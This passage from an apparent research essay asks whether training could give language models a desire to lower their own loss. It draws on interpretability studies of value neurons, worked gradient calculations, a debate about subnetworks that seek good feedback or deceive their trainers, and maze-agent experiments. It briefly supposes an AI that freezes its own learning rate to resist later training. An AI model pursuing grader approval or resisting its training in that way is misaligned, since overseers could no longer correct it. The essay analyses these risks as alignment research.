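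The researchers searched the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. One feature in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of a standard learning algorithm fitted to the model's choices. Switching it off made the model play significantly worse. In a second task, the model predicted the moves of other agents on a 5-by-5 grid. Switching off four TD-like features reduced its accuracy, while switching off unrelated features in the same blocks had little effect.

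The evidence again comes from an intervention, and the model uses the signal to choose its moves. This resembles a desire for reward more than anything an entropy neuron does. But the reward is points in a story, and collecting them doesn't affect any training loss. Representing what players learn from rewards would also help a model predict text about those players. The finding shows only that some of the parts needed for a desire to lower the model's own loss are available.

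In a third task, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk through a network of 15 named points and predicted each next point. Some of its features correlated strongly with a version of the TD error that measures surprise about which points come up, both now and later. This version is closer to realized token error because the next point is also the next item in the text, but it still measures error about the structure of the walk.

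### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons

The study that comes closest to finding a reward system inside a language model appeared in February 2026. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small separate network, to read a model's activations and predict whether its answer to a problem would be correct. The probe learned by reducing its own TD errors. At each token its forecast had to agree with the forecast at the next one, and the last forecast had to agree with the result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers then discarded the probe's inputs from the least important upwards. Its accuracy hardly fell even when less than 1% remained, and they named the survivors "value neurons". (These are single entries in the model's working state, so the word means something different here from what it means for entropy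 neurons.)

Before the model began its answer, the activity of its value neurons could be used to predict whether it would get the problem right. The average score was 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Question length alone scored 0.62, so part of the signal may be a rough estimate of difficulty. The model's confidence in its first token scored 0.48, no better than guessing. At least in this setting, a signal for token loss would have been useless for predicting correctness.

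Removing value neurons did a lot of damage. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, setting the top 1% to zero in a single early layer cut accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.2% to 20.3%, on average over four layers. Removing random neurons instead left it at 74.6%. For one of those layers, Xu and colleagues also tested other kinds of question:

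| Benchmark | Type of question | Intact model | Value neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

This striking pattern doesn't show that the model uses these neurons to judge how well it is doing. They may carry something else that reasoning needs and that also predicts success. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and note that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. A more telling test would raise or lower the value signal moderately and see whether the model checks its work more or less often. For now, the correlation puts value neurons on the first rung for correctness, and it is a plausible guess that they reach the second.

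"Dopamine neurons" are named after brain cells that respond to unexpected reward. To find them, the researchers had the model complete each partial solution many times and measured how much each paragraph raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer. They then trained a second probe to predict these changes from the activations, again using a small set of neurons. The activation of one of these neurons peaked when the model reached a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. Removing the top fifth of value neurons from earlier layers shifted these peaks and dips, while removing a random fifth changed little.

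The researchers also used this signal to guide the model's writing. For each paragraph, they had the model write four candidates and kept the one with the highest score from the dopamine probe. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when candidates were chosen at random. This is a third-rung process, with progress towards a correct answer in place of low loss, but the researchers' program compares the candidates, not the network. The result doesn't show whether prediction training can build such a process inside a network.

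Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created the value neurons. Xu and colleagues ran the same search on the Qwen model before that training. Of the neurons that ranked in the top 1% in either version, 28% did so in both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Training on text prediction was apparently enough to give the model information about whether a solution would succeed.

It is unclear whether the value neurons track correctness or the grader's verdict, because the reward in these experiments was 1 exactly when the answer was correct. An experimenter could separate the two by checking whether the neurons' activations rise for a wrong answer that a faulty grader is sure to accept.

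## When does gradient descent strengthen a weak loss-tracking circuit?

Entropy neurons show that a network can use an internal signal to lower its confidence where it would otherwise make high-loss mistakes. Gradient descent would have to keep strengthening such a signal well beyond that first use to turn it into a motive. A short calculation shows when gradient descent will do this.

### The condition for growth

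Suppose a circuit computes a signal u, which is larger when the network is likely to be wrong. A connection of strength g, the circuit's gain, carries the signal to the output, where it adds g · u · dᵢ to the score of each possible answer i. The numbers dᵢ describe which answers the circuit promotes and which it holds back. At each step, gradient descent changes the gain by

Δg = −η · dL/dg

where L is the average loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The gain therefore rises only while dL/dg is negative, meaning that slightly more influence for the circuit would slightly lower the loss.

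In next-token prediction, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The slope for the gain is therefore

dL/dg = average of u · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · dᵢ

The slope is negative only if the circuit is active where the network's probabilities are wrong in a consistent direction and pushes them the other way. Correlating with loss is not enough, because the formula doesn't include the size of the loss. For example, if a text reports the tosses of a fair coin, the loss is high at every toss, but a network that gives heads and tails 50% each has no consistent error to correct.

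A weak circuit also grows slowly at first, because the gradient for the weights that compute u passes back through the same connection and is therefore proportional to the gain g. With a gain of exactly zero, training can't improve the signal by this route at all, so the signal must already exist for some other reason. With a gain of 0.01, the gradient is one hundredth of what it would be with a gain of 1. Growth speeds up as the signal and the connection strengthen each other, but other circuits may remove the error in the meantime.

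### Growth that stops at calibration

Suppose a network chooses between two answers. It computes a single score, or logit, z, and gives its favoured answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). It always uses z = 2.944, which means 95% confidence. The favoured answer is right 95% of the time in easy contexts, but only 60% of the time in hard ones. The average loss in hard contexts is −0.6 ln 0.95 − 0.4 ln 0.05 = 1.229 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

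Now add a signal u that is 1 in hard contexts and 0 in easy ones, and let it scale the logit down:

z = 2.944 (1 − gu)

In hard contexts, the slope of the loss with respect to z is p − 0.6, and z falls by 2.944 for each unit of the gain g. At g = 0, p − 0.6 is 0.35, so the slope of the loss with respect to g is 0.35 × (−2.944) = −1.03, and gradient descent raises g.

| Gain g | Confidence in hard contexts | Loss in hard contexts (nats) | dL/dg |
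|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 1.229 | −1.03 |
| 0.25 | 90.1% | 0.988 | −0.89 |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 0.795 | −0.63 |
| 0.75 | 67.6% | 0.686 | −0.22 |
| 0.862 | 60.0% | 0.673 | 0 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.693 | +0.29 |

Training amplifies the signal, which starts with no influence and ends up removing 86% of the logit in hard contexts, where the loss falls by 45%. The gain stops growing once the network is calibrated, because beyond that point the loss would rise with the gain and training would reduce it again.

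The circuit can also grow in less simple cases than this example. If hard contexts make up a tenth of the data, the slope is a tenth as steep, but the gain still stops at 0.862. The signal doesn't need to be accurate either. The network starts out calibrated in easy contexts, so a signal that is sometimes active there barely raises the loss at first. Even a crude loss-tracking circuit can therefore start to grow, though it will stop at a lower gain.

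Suppose instead that the network already gives 60% in hard contexts before the circuit influences its output. The signal still separates the two kinds of context perfectly, since the average loss is 0.673 in hard ones and 0.199 in easy ones. But the slope is proportional to 0.60 − 0.60, so it is zero and the connection never forms. This is the counterpart, in training, of Gollakota and colleagues' result that extra information about loss exists only where a predictor is miscalibrated. When a circuit does grow, it reduces the miscalibration that drives its growth.

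### What would keep it growing

Once the network's confidence matches its accuracy, knowing how often it is wrong can't lower the loss any further. To do that, it would need information about *which* answer is right. Gradient descent will strengthen each further step from tracking error toward wanting low loss only if that step provides such information or has some benefit unrelated to the prediction.

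On the third rung, an internal process compares candidate outputs by their predicted loss. Suppose the network's internal estimate is that its favoured answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the process considers outputs of 50%, 60% and 70%. Their expected losses are 0.693, 0.673 and 0.696, so it picks 60%, the same as the estimate. In general, expected loss is lowest when the output matches the estimate used to calculate it. The comparison can therefore lower the actual loss only if examining a candidate brings in information that the first guess left out, much as trying a word in a crossword reveals whether it fits the crossing words. Gradient descent would then strengthen the comparison for as long as it kept finding such information.

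The fourth rung needs training situations in which actions affect the score. Suppose a circuit adds g to the logit of one action, which the model takes with probability π. If that action earns an average reward of R₁ and the alternative earns R₀, the slope of the expected reward is

dJ/dg = π (1 − π)(R₁ − R₀)

With the grader that fails 5 of every 100 correct programs, R₁ is 1.00 for a policy that accounts for these errors and R₀ is 0.95 for one that doesn't. If the model follows the better policy one time in a thousand, the slope is 0.00005. If it follows that policy half the time, the slope is 0.0125, or 250 times as steep. Growth is very slow at first, but it continues until the model almost always follows the better policy, whereas a confidence signal stops growing partway. If the two policies earn the same reward, the slope is zero no matter how well the circuit represents reward.

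Gradient descent strengthens a fixed habit just as much as a circuit that works out what the grader will accept, if both produce the same output. To favour the circuit, training has to keep changing which actions are rewarded.

Moving from the fourth rung to the fifth changes no action during training, so the loss has zero slope in that direction. Many developers also use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero and would gradually weaken any extra circuitry that doesn't lower the loss.

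Some writers on alignment expect that training will eventually require losses so low that only a network that tries to do well, or reasons about its own training, can reach them. If they are right, these traits would provide the missing benefit. Others reject this assumption, and the calculation does not support it for prediction. The lowest average loss a predictor can reach depends on how much its information reveals about the next word, and wanting a low loss does not add to that information.

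### Circuits compete for the same error

Any of a network's many circuits may correct the mistake that a loss-tracking circuit would correct. In the two-answer example, let circuit A send a signal of 1 in hard contexts and circuit B a signal of 0.2. Their gains, *a* and *b*, start at zero and have the same learning rate, and the logit is 2.944 (1 − *a* − 0.2*b*). Every update raises *a* five times as much as *b*. The gains stop changing when the network reaches calibration, with *a* at 0.829 and *b* at 0.166. Circuit A then supplies 96% of the correction and B only 4%, because B's gain grows more slowly and each unit of it changes the logit less.

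This effect is called *gradient starvation*, a name from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The paper analyses a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second, where either feature is enough to identify the class. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because it soon classifies most examples correctly using the common one. Once it gives the right class a probability of 99%, the gradient on that example's score has a magnitude of 0.01, compared with 0.5 when it was guessing. The paper also describes a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, altered so that light intensity was a far more frequent clue than whiskers or the outline of the body. The network failed to learn the ordinary clues, even though they were all still in the photographs.

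*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a two-layer network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line was enough, and the network reached a negligible loss using the horizontal position alone, ignoring the vertical pattern.

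So a useful circuit can still fail to grow if another circuit that is learned faster helps on the same examples. This could hold back a loss-seeking motive, because success at the task almost always brings low loss, and circuits for the task will usually be learned faster. But starvation removes the gradient only on examples that the faster circuit handles well. If a faulty grader marks down correct programs, for example, skill at writing correct programs can't recover the lost points, whereas a circuit that models the grader could.

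### A subnetwork that cares about loss from the start

The calculation so far assumes that a motive has to develop from a simple signal. In 2022, a proponent of the shard argument and a sceptic debated whether part of a large, untrained network might already model the training process and aim at low loss. In that case, training would only have to strengthen that part.

The idea draws on the lottery-ticket hypothesis, which in its best-known form says that a large, randomly initialised network contains much smaller subnetworks that could learn the task well if trained alone. A stronger form says that some subnetworks already perform the task, and training mainly uncovers them. The sceptic needed something close to the stronger form. He thought it reasonable to expect that a small network wouldn't model its own training in detail, but argued that in a sufficiently large one, random subnetworks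 would already embody both the wanted hypothesis and the unwanted one ("do whatever gets good feedback"), and learning would have to distinguish between them. The proponent summarised this view more bluntly, as a subnetwork that cares about low loss and "gets promoted", and called it bogus.

The proponent replied that gradient updates follow the direction in which loss falls fastest for a given step size, and he expected most of that movement to go into simpler computations than a model of the training process. He also pointed out that a network has no access to its loss function, its gradients or (apart from traces in its weights) its past data. He thought the sceptic's argument singled out one hypothesis without good reason, since the few gradients of early training are consistent with an enormous range of motives and internal structures. He added that the same argument would count against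 any loss function, even a perfect one. He admitted that this sweeping conclusion didn't make the argument less credible, but he doubted that the sceptic accepted the conclusion.

The sceptic replied that the appeal to simplicity was the crux. He thought a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process would more or less solve the problem of networks that deceive their trainers, but nobody had found one. Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program probably fails, because the shortest program that accounts for a large amount of data from our universe may well contain a model of our universe, including the training process. Counting the parts of a circuit doesn't help much either, because small circuits that perform complex tasks resemble algorithms more than lookup tables, so they also have to model the world.

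The proponent then narrowed his claim. He claimed only that modeling its training, or deceiving anyone, would not be the first thing a network learned to do. Early training builds low-level features, such as edge detectors in an image network, because they are active on many examples and need few steps to construct. These features then shape later training.

The proponent is right that whether a circuit exists and whether training strengthens it are separate questions, and the gain formula makes this distinction more precise. A subnetwork that wants low loss must still contain or use an ordinary predictor, and training strengthens that predictor. Training strengthens the part that does the wanting only if that part improves the output beyond what the predictor already achieves.

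Gradient descent also can't strengthen each subnetwork separately, so their number matters less than it seems. A network with a million weights has 2^1,000,000 subnetworks, counting every way of including or leaving out each weight, but gradient descent adjusts only a million numbers, and changing one weight affects every subnetwork that contains it. Another participant in the wider debate suggested that harmless subnetworks might outnumber a harmful one that performs just as well. If 100 equally strong circuits correct the same error from the same starting point, each ends up supplying 1% of the correction.

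The proponent's point about what the network sees is weaker, because a circuit can estimate the loss from the network's own probabilities. The reply makes it unlikely that a network has a model of training at the start of training, but gives little reason to doubt that it has one after reading a large part of the internet. The sceptic seems to have the stronger argument on simplicity, because the proponent expected certain directions to be simple but offered no measure that would confirm it.

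They also disagreed about what would happen if both motives grew. Suppose one motive values option A at 1 and option B at 2, while the other values A at 2 and B at 1. A system that gives the first motive 51% of the weight and maximizes the weighted sum gets 1.49 from A and 1.51 from B, so it chooses B every time. A system that bargains between its motives might flip a coin. The sceptic worried about the first kind of system, in which a slightly stronger wish for good feedback could decide every such choice. The proponent expected a system more like the second, because several shards would bid on each plan and oppose plans that served only one of them. Neither had evidence about how trained networks combine motives, so it is hard to say how strong a loss-seeking motive must become before it matters.

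### Does the order of learning matter?

Much of the proponent's case depends on timing. He imagined a network that first learns from text and human examples and then receives reward for approaching a diamond. If the first rewards strengthen its concept of a diamond, it comes to value diamonds. By the time it understands reward and training, it already does what earns reward, so almost no gradient is left to strengthen a motive directed at the training process, an effect called gradient starvation. He thinks avoiding such motives probably depends more on when developers give rewards than on what they reward.

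The sceptic disagreed, with low confidence, on the basis of what researchers call the tangent space. If training moves the weights only a short way from their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network's output f on an input x:

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here Δ is the total change in the weights, and ∇f, the effect of each weight on the output, stays fixed. In this picture, every hypothesis that training could select is available at the start as a direction in which the weights can move, so training doesn't invent new features. The sceptic added that the loss is nearly linear over the region that training covers. A given piece of data then pushes the weights in roughly the same direction whether it arrives early or late, so order makes little difference. He thought this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning.

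The proponent objected that this would prove too much. An AI that cares about diamonds could learn how its training works and set its own learning rate to zero, after which no later data could change it. This case shows that the order of training data can matter in principle, but only for a system that controls its own training.

Linearity of the output may put every hypothesis within reach from the beginning, but it doesn't give each of them a steady push. In the two-answer example, the logit is an exactly linear function of the gain, yet the slope of the loss goes from −1.03 to zero as the network improves. The example with two rival circuits is linear too, and the faster circuit still deprives the slower one of gradient. A steady push would require the *loss* to be linear, which can't remain true in a training run that ends with its gradients close to zero.

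Developers usually shuffle the text for next-token training, so the data have little order, although the network still learns some features before others. Reinforcement learning comes later, often in several stages with different goals. If the order of training affects motives, the effect should be easiest to see between these stages.

### Early goals in maze agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with small agents in 8-by-8 mazes. Each goal was an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on one goal each. Eight copies of each then trained further, each on a different second goal, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

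The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on, and ran 100 episodes per pair. Nothing in training determined what an agent should do with two objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. The researchers fitted one score per object to three quarters of an agent's pairs, and these scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

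Agents kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Earlier training could also limit the new preferences an agent learned, as expected from gradient starvation. If an agent had already trained on another red object, training on a red cross mostly strengthened its preference for red, and it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

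To explain these patterns, Brown and Young modelled an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version of their model, training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape by equal amounts until they add up to 1. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are worth 0.5 each. If the second stage trains on a red cross, that object is already worth 0.5, so training adds only 0.25 to each of its features, bringing red to 0.75 and cross to 0.25. Without the first stage, cross would have reached 0.5. Diamond stays at 0.5 because the second stage doesn't train it. In the reverse order, cross ends at 0.5 and diamond at 0.25. If the goals are instead a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end at 0.5 in either order.

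In the experiments, order likewise had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature. The model's values are a linear function of its internal variables, so this is another case where order can matter despite linearity.

Across all the agents, however, order explained only a little. The researchers fitted their full model to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze, and compared it with versions that ignored part of the training history. The figures below show how far each version's predictions were from the observed choices, so lower is better.

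| Version of the model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full training history | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Both goals, but not their order | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Last goal only | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

Ignoring the first goal makes the predictions much worse. Ignoring only the order has little effect in the first column and somewhat more in the second. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains a fairly small part of the variation, and they suspect that their model doesn't yet fully capture this effect. So the proponent was right that early values can persist and inhibit later ones, and the sceptic's guess that order matters little is a decent approximation for most pairs of goals.

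A desire for low loss would resemble a second goal that shares a feature with the first, because whatever achieves the task usually lowers the loss too. By analogy, earlier training on the task should weaken such a desire. It wouldn't necessarily prevent the desire, because the cross in the simplified example still ends at 0.25.

The analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. The proponent's timing argument depends on values forming before the network understands training, but a language model has usually been trained on text about reward and grading before it receives its first reward. If early rewards strengthened computations about the grader, these could persist and hinder motives directed at the task. However, we can't tell from the maze agents how often a concept of the grader becomes a motive.

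The experiments were also limited to one kind of image-processing network with 4.8 million parameters, one training algorithm, one or two stages, and a single random seed per agent. Longer training might weaken the influence of early values. Agents of this size also can't test the sceptic's claim about subnetworks, which concerned much larger networks. He said he doubted that experiments on present systems could settle what happens in far more capable ones.

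The competing goals were also visible objects, and none of them was the reward itself. The agents had something close to a loss-tracking circuit, because their training algorithm adds a second output that estimates future reward. This output and the one that chooses movements are computed from the same internal features, but neither feeds into the other, so gradient descent had no connection between them to strengthen. An experiment on amplification would have to add a weak connection from the reward estimate to the movement output and record whether it grows, both before and after the agent has learned to reach its goal.

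## Can prediction training build an internal process that minimizes a loss?

Gradient descent strengthens an internal optimizer only while the optimizer supplies new information about the next token. The optimizer can get this information from earlier text. For example, given the sequence 1, 2, 4, a process that works out the rule can predict the fourth number. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, proposed that next-token training alone can build such a process, and that the process runs gradient descent on an error of its own. This is the clearest known case of anything like the third rung, where a process inside the network searches for the output with the lowest predicted loss.

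Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a pattern from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. This ability is called in-context learning. The proposal is that the network does this by fitting a small temporary model to the examples and using that model to predict what comes next.

### One attention layer, one gradient step

Suppose that every item in a sequence comes from the previous one by the same rule, x(t+1) = Wx(t), and that W differs from sequence to sequence. The network can estimate W by choosing a guess Φ that fits the pairs of neighbouring items already in the context. The error of this fit is

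L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖x(i+1) − Φx(i)‖²

where the sum runs over those pairs. Finding the Φ that minimizes L is a least-squares problem, and L is the inner loss. One gradient step from a starting guess Φ₀, with step size η, gives

Φ₁ = Φ₀ + η Σ (x(i+1) − Φ₀x(i)) x(i)ᵀ

When the items are single numbers, the last factor is just x(i). The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs 1→2 and 2→4. If Φ starts at 0, the inner loss is ½(2² + 4²) = 10. With η = 0.1, the step is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, which moves Φ to 1 and reduces the inner loss to 2.5. The prediction for the next item is then 1 × 4 = 4. A second step would raise the prediction to 6 and a third to 7, approaching the right answer, 8.

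An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can produce the same 4. For each earlier position, it multiplies a *value* by the match between that position's *key* and the current position's *query*, then adds up the results. In linear attention, a simplified version, the match is the product of key and query. In this example, the key is the first item of a pair, the value is η times the second item, and the query is the current item, 4. The pair 1→2 contributes 0.1 × 2 × (1 × 4) = 0.8, and the pair 2→4 contributes 0.1 × 4 × (2 × 4) = 3.2, for a total of 4. If Φ₀ isn't zero, the value is η times the error of Φ₀'s prediction.

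The layer applies the effect of the gradient step directly to the prediction. It doesn't compare candidate outputs or calculate the inner loss, so the figures 10 and 2.5 appear nowhere in the network. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires a search and an explicitly represented objective, so a single layer like this is a borderline case at best.

### What the trained networks did

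To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict artificial sequences of vectors. They drew a new random W for every sequence, so a network couldn't succeed by memorizing one rule.

After training, the weights of a single layer of linear attention matched the construction almost exactly, and its loss converged to that of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size and starting guess. In deeper linear networks, 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention head with almost no drop in accuracy. These networks performed almost exactly as well as an algorithm that first rescales the inputs so that a gradient step makes more progress. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for its own accuracy, not to imitate the networks, which makes the match more convincing.

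Standard transformers with three and seven layers gave similar results. The first layer learned to copy each item to the next position, so that each position held both its own item and the previous one, as the construction requires. In later layers, a simple probe could predict the next item increasingly accurately. This evidence is less direct than reading the weights of a single layer, because a different algorithm that improved at the same rate would also fit it.

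### A proof for the one-layer case

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked out when gradient descent has to arrive at this solution for one layer of linear attention. Experiments can't show this, so they analyzed mathematically how the weights change during training. They used diagonal matrices W whose entries have absolute value 1, so each coordinate of x evolves separately and keeps its size, and they took the limit of infinitely small training steps.

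In the proof, every weight that affects the prediction starts at zero, except in two blocks. One block, *a* times the identity matrix, compares the current item with the first item of each earlier pair. The other, *b* times the identity matrix, passes the second item of the pair to the output. The network therefore starts with the right connections, and training only has to set their strength.

The condition on the data concerns the first item of each sequence. Multiply together powers of up to four different coordinates of that item. If at least one coordinate appears only to the first power, the average of the product must be zero. Certain averages of fourth and sixth powers must also be finite. Independent coordinates with mean zero meet the condition if their moments are finite, as those of a normal distribution are. The condition keeps the gradient at zero for all the other weights,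 so the network keeps its initial form while *a* and *b* change according to

da/dτ = b(c₂ − c₁ab)

db/dτ = a(c₂ − c₁ab)

Here τ is training time, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the data. Each strength makes the other grow faster, as with the signal and gain of a loss-tracking circuit, and if both started at zero, neither would ever grow. Growth stops when ab = c₂/c₁. Zheng and colleagues prove that the network then predicts by taking exactly one gradient step on the inner loss, starting from a guess of zero.

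In the simulations, networks that started from small random weights reached the same diagonal form, although the step size differed between coordinates. Training can apparently also build the wiring, at least in a network this simple.

The resulting optimizer can be a poor one. If the first item comes from a normal distribution, the prediction averages only a fifth of the true value, however long the context is, because the layer has one step size for all sequences. In a long context, a coordinate of size s needs a step proportional to 1/s² to be predicted correctly, but the squared error in training gives large coordinates much more weight. With a standard deviation of 1, training produces a step that is correct for coordinates of size √5, or about 2.2. For a coordinate of size 1, that step predicts a fifth of the true value and removes only 36% of the inner loss. A larger step would lower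 the inner loss further there, but it would raise the training loss overall. When every sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, one step size suits them all and the network learns to predict correctly.

Such a network learns plain gradient descent only under special conditions. Zheng and colleagues examined sequences whose first item is always a list of ones, which breaks the data condition. Weights outside the two diagonals then receive gradients, and the trained network doesn't take a plain gradient step. In simulations it seemed to learn a preconditioned step, in which a matrix first rescales and mixes the directions of the gradient. Training still produced a network that fits a model to its context.

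### Do large language models do this?

For large language models the evidence is weaker, and much of it concerns mathematical equivalence. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that a context affects a transformer block's output just as a small change to the block's weights would. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to modern language models. In one test, the researchers asked Gemma 3 for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and computed new weights for every token, and the model produced the same text.

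The model never carries out these weight changes, as Dherin and colleagues stress, and infinitely many different changes would give the same output. They therefore don't show that a language model trains itself as it reads. The changes can be written as gradient descent, but so can any sequence of changes if the loss may be different at each step. *Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rewriting to design better networks, with the network's own output as the target of each step. That is a reasonable way to design a network, but it isn't evidence that training has produced an optimizer. Dherin and colleagues' more informative result comes from a small transformer trained on linear regression, where the implied weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from real fine-tuning on the same examples.

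*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) tested directly whether LLaMA-7B learns from examples in its prompt by gradient descent, and found evidence against it. Giving the model examples of a task in its prompt changed its outputs differently from training it on the same examples. Reordering eight examples in the prompt also changed its predictions, whereas a gradient step on the average loss over all eight doesn't depend on their order. These results rule out an exact match with ordinary fine-tuning but not some other inner loss, and the paper left the broader question open.

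Some results look more like a network recognizing a task it already knows than fitting a new model to the examples. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examined 12 language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. As a model saw more examples of a familiar task, its internal state moved towards a direction that represents that task. In a related test with three personas, the share of the state that matched the right persona rose from a third to 0.95 after 128 statements. For unfamiliar tasks, the internal states stayed almost entirely outside these directions, so gradient-like fitting could still play a part there.

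A network can also minimize an inner loss without lowering it step by step. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on simple regression mainly learned to calculate the answer directly. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, this means dividing 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 by 1² + 2², or 10 by 5, which gives W = 2.

Designers have built gradient descent on an inner loss into some recent language models. A DeltaNet layer stores a matrix Φ that predicts a value v from a key k. For each new token, it compares the prediction with the actual value and changes Φ in proportion to the error, which is one gradient step on ½‖v − Φk‖². According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 are of a related type called Gated DeltaNet. Removing them multiplies the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) by more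 than 35,000, while removing the attention layers that make up the other quarter multiplies it by about 82.

*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) went further with a layer that solves its least-squares problem to the optimum at every token. In language models of up to a billion parameters, it reached a lower loss than ordinary transformers of the same general design, although the transformers remained better at recalling details from the context. Better inner optimization can therefore lower the training loss on real text, so gradient descent may build some of it into networks whose designers didn't. In both designs, training still sets the keys and values, which determine what the inner loss measures.

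### The inner loss and the training loss

The synthetic experiments and the proof support one part of the gradual-amplification hypothesis. Training steps that each improve prediction can build a process that lowers a loss, without any selection for a desire to lower it. But the process lowers a different loss from the one used in training.

| | Inner loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How well a temporary model fits tokens already in the context | How well the network predicted the next token |
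| Where the calculation happens | Implicitly, inside the network | Outside the network, once the answer is available |
| What it changes | The temporary model Φ | The network's weights |
| When it applies | Whenever the network processes a sequence | Only during training |

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that an inner objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. Von Oswald and colleagues tested their trained networks on a different kind of data, lists of unrelated question-and-answer pairs in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, where the task was to predict each y from its x. The networks' internal process still fitted every neighbouring pair, including the meaningless step from each answer to the next question, even though this made the predictions less accurate. The predictions briefly got worse at first, then improved with more examples, but less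 than they could have.

Lowering the inner loss selects among values of Φ, and the only result is a prediction, so the inner loss is also not a preference about the world.

To target the training loss, the process would first need an estimate of it. The entropy of the output could serve as that estimate, but a process that simply reduced entropy would push every prediction towards certainty. If two words are each right half the time, raising the probability of one from 50% to 99% increases the average loss from 0.69 to 2.31, so training would weaken such a process.

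The internal process would also need something it can adjust to affect the training loss beyond the current prediction. Adjusting the temporary model can't do this, because that model lasts only as long as the context. That leaves the network's outputs, and whether a predictor's outputs can affect its later loss is a separate question.

Ordinary text contains no record of the network's own loss, but a prompt can contain scores. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studied models that receive sample outputs with evaluation scores. The models shifted towards outputs like the high-scoring samples, and their attention to each sample strongly correlated with its score. If those scores came from the grader used in reinforcement learning, the model's internal process and the training process would both use the same scores. The model might still only be imitating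 the high-scoring samples.

Gradient descent would also have to favour the change from tracking error to desiring low loss. Next-token prediction produces no gradient toward that change once the network is calibrated. Reinforcement learning with scores in the context could produce one, since a model that uses the scores may get more reward than one that ignores them.

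## Could a pure predictor act on a wish for low loss?

The fourth rung requires a system to act in order to lower its loss. A predictor can act only through its outputs, and under teacher forcing these don't change the corpus, the text it trains on. A small example shows what this means for a wish for low loss, and what changes once a model writes its own text.

### Two tokens and their continuations

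Suppose a passage can continue with token A or token B, and each occurs half the time in the corpus. After A, one next token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, for an entropy of 0.056 nats. After B, two tokens are equally likely, for an entropy of 0.693 nats. A network that wanted low loss on the whole passage would be better off if A came up more often.

A predictor that reports the true probabilities gives A and B 50% each. Its expected loss is 0.693 nats on the first token and (0.056 + 0.693)/2 = 0.375 on the continuation, for a total of 1.068. If the model instead gives A 90%, its expected loss on the first token rises to −½ ln 0.9 − ½ ln 0.1 = 1.204. The expected loss on the continuation is still 0.375, because B still comes up half the time, so the total rises to 1.579.

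Honest prediction is therefore already the best way to get low loss. A network that wanted low loss and understood its training would give A a probability of 50%, and so would a network that wanted nothing. Their losses are equal, so the gradient can't favour either. Only a network that wanted low loss and misunderstood its situation would do worse, and training would correct its output.

### When the model writes the text

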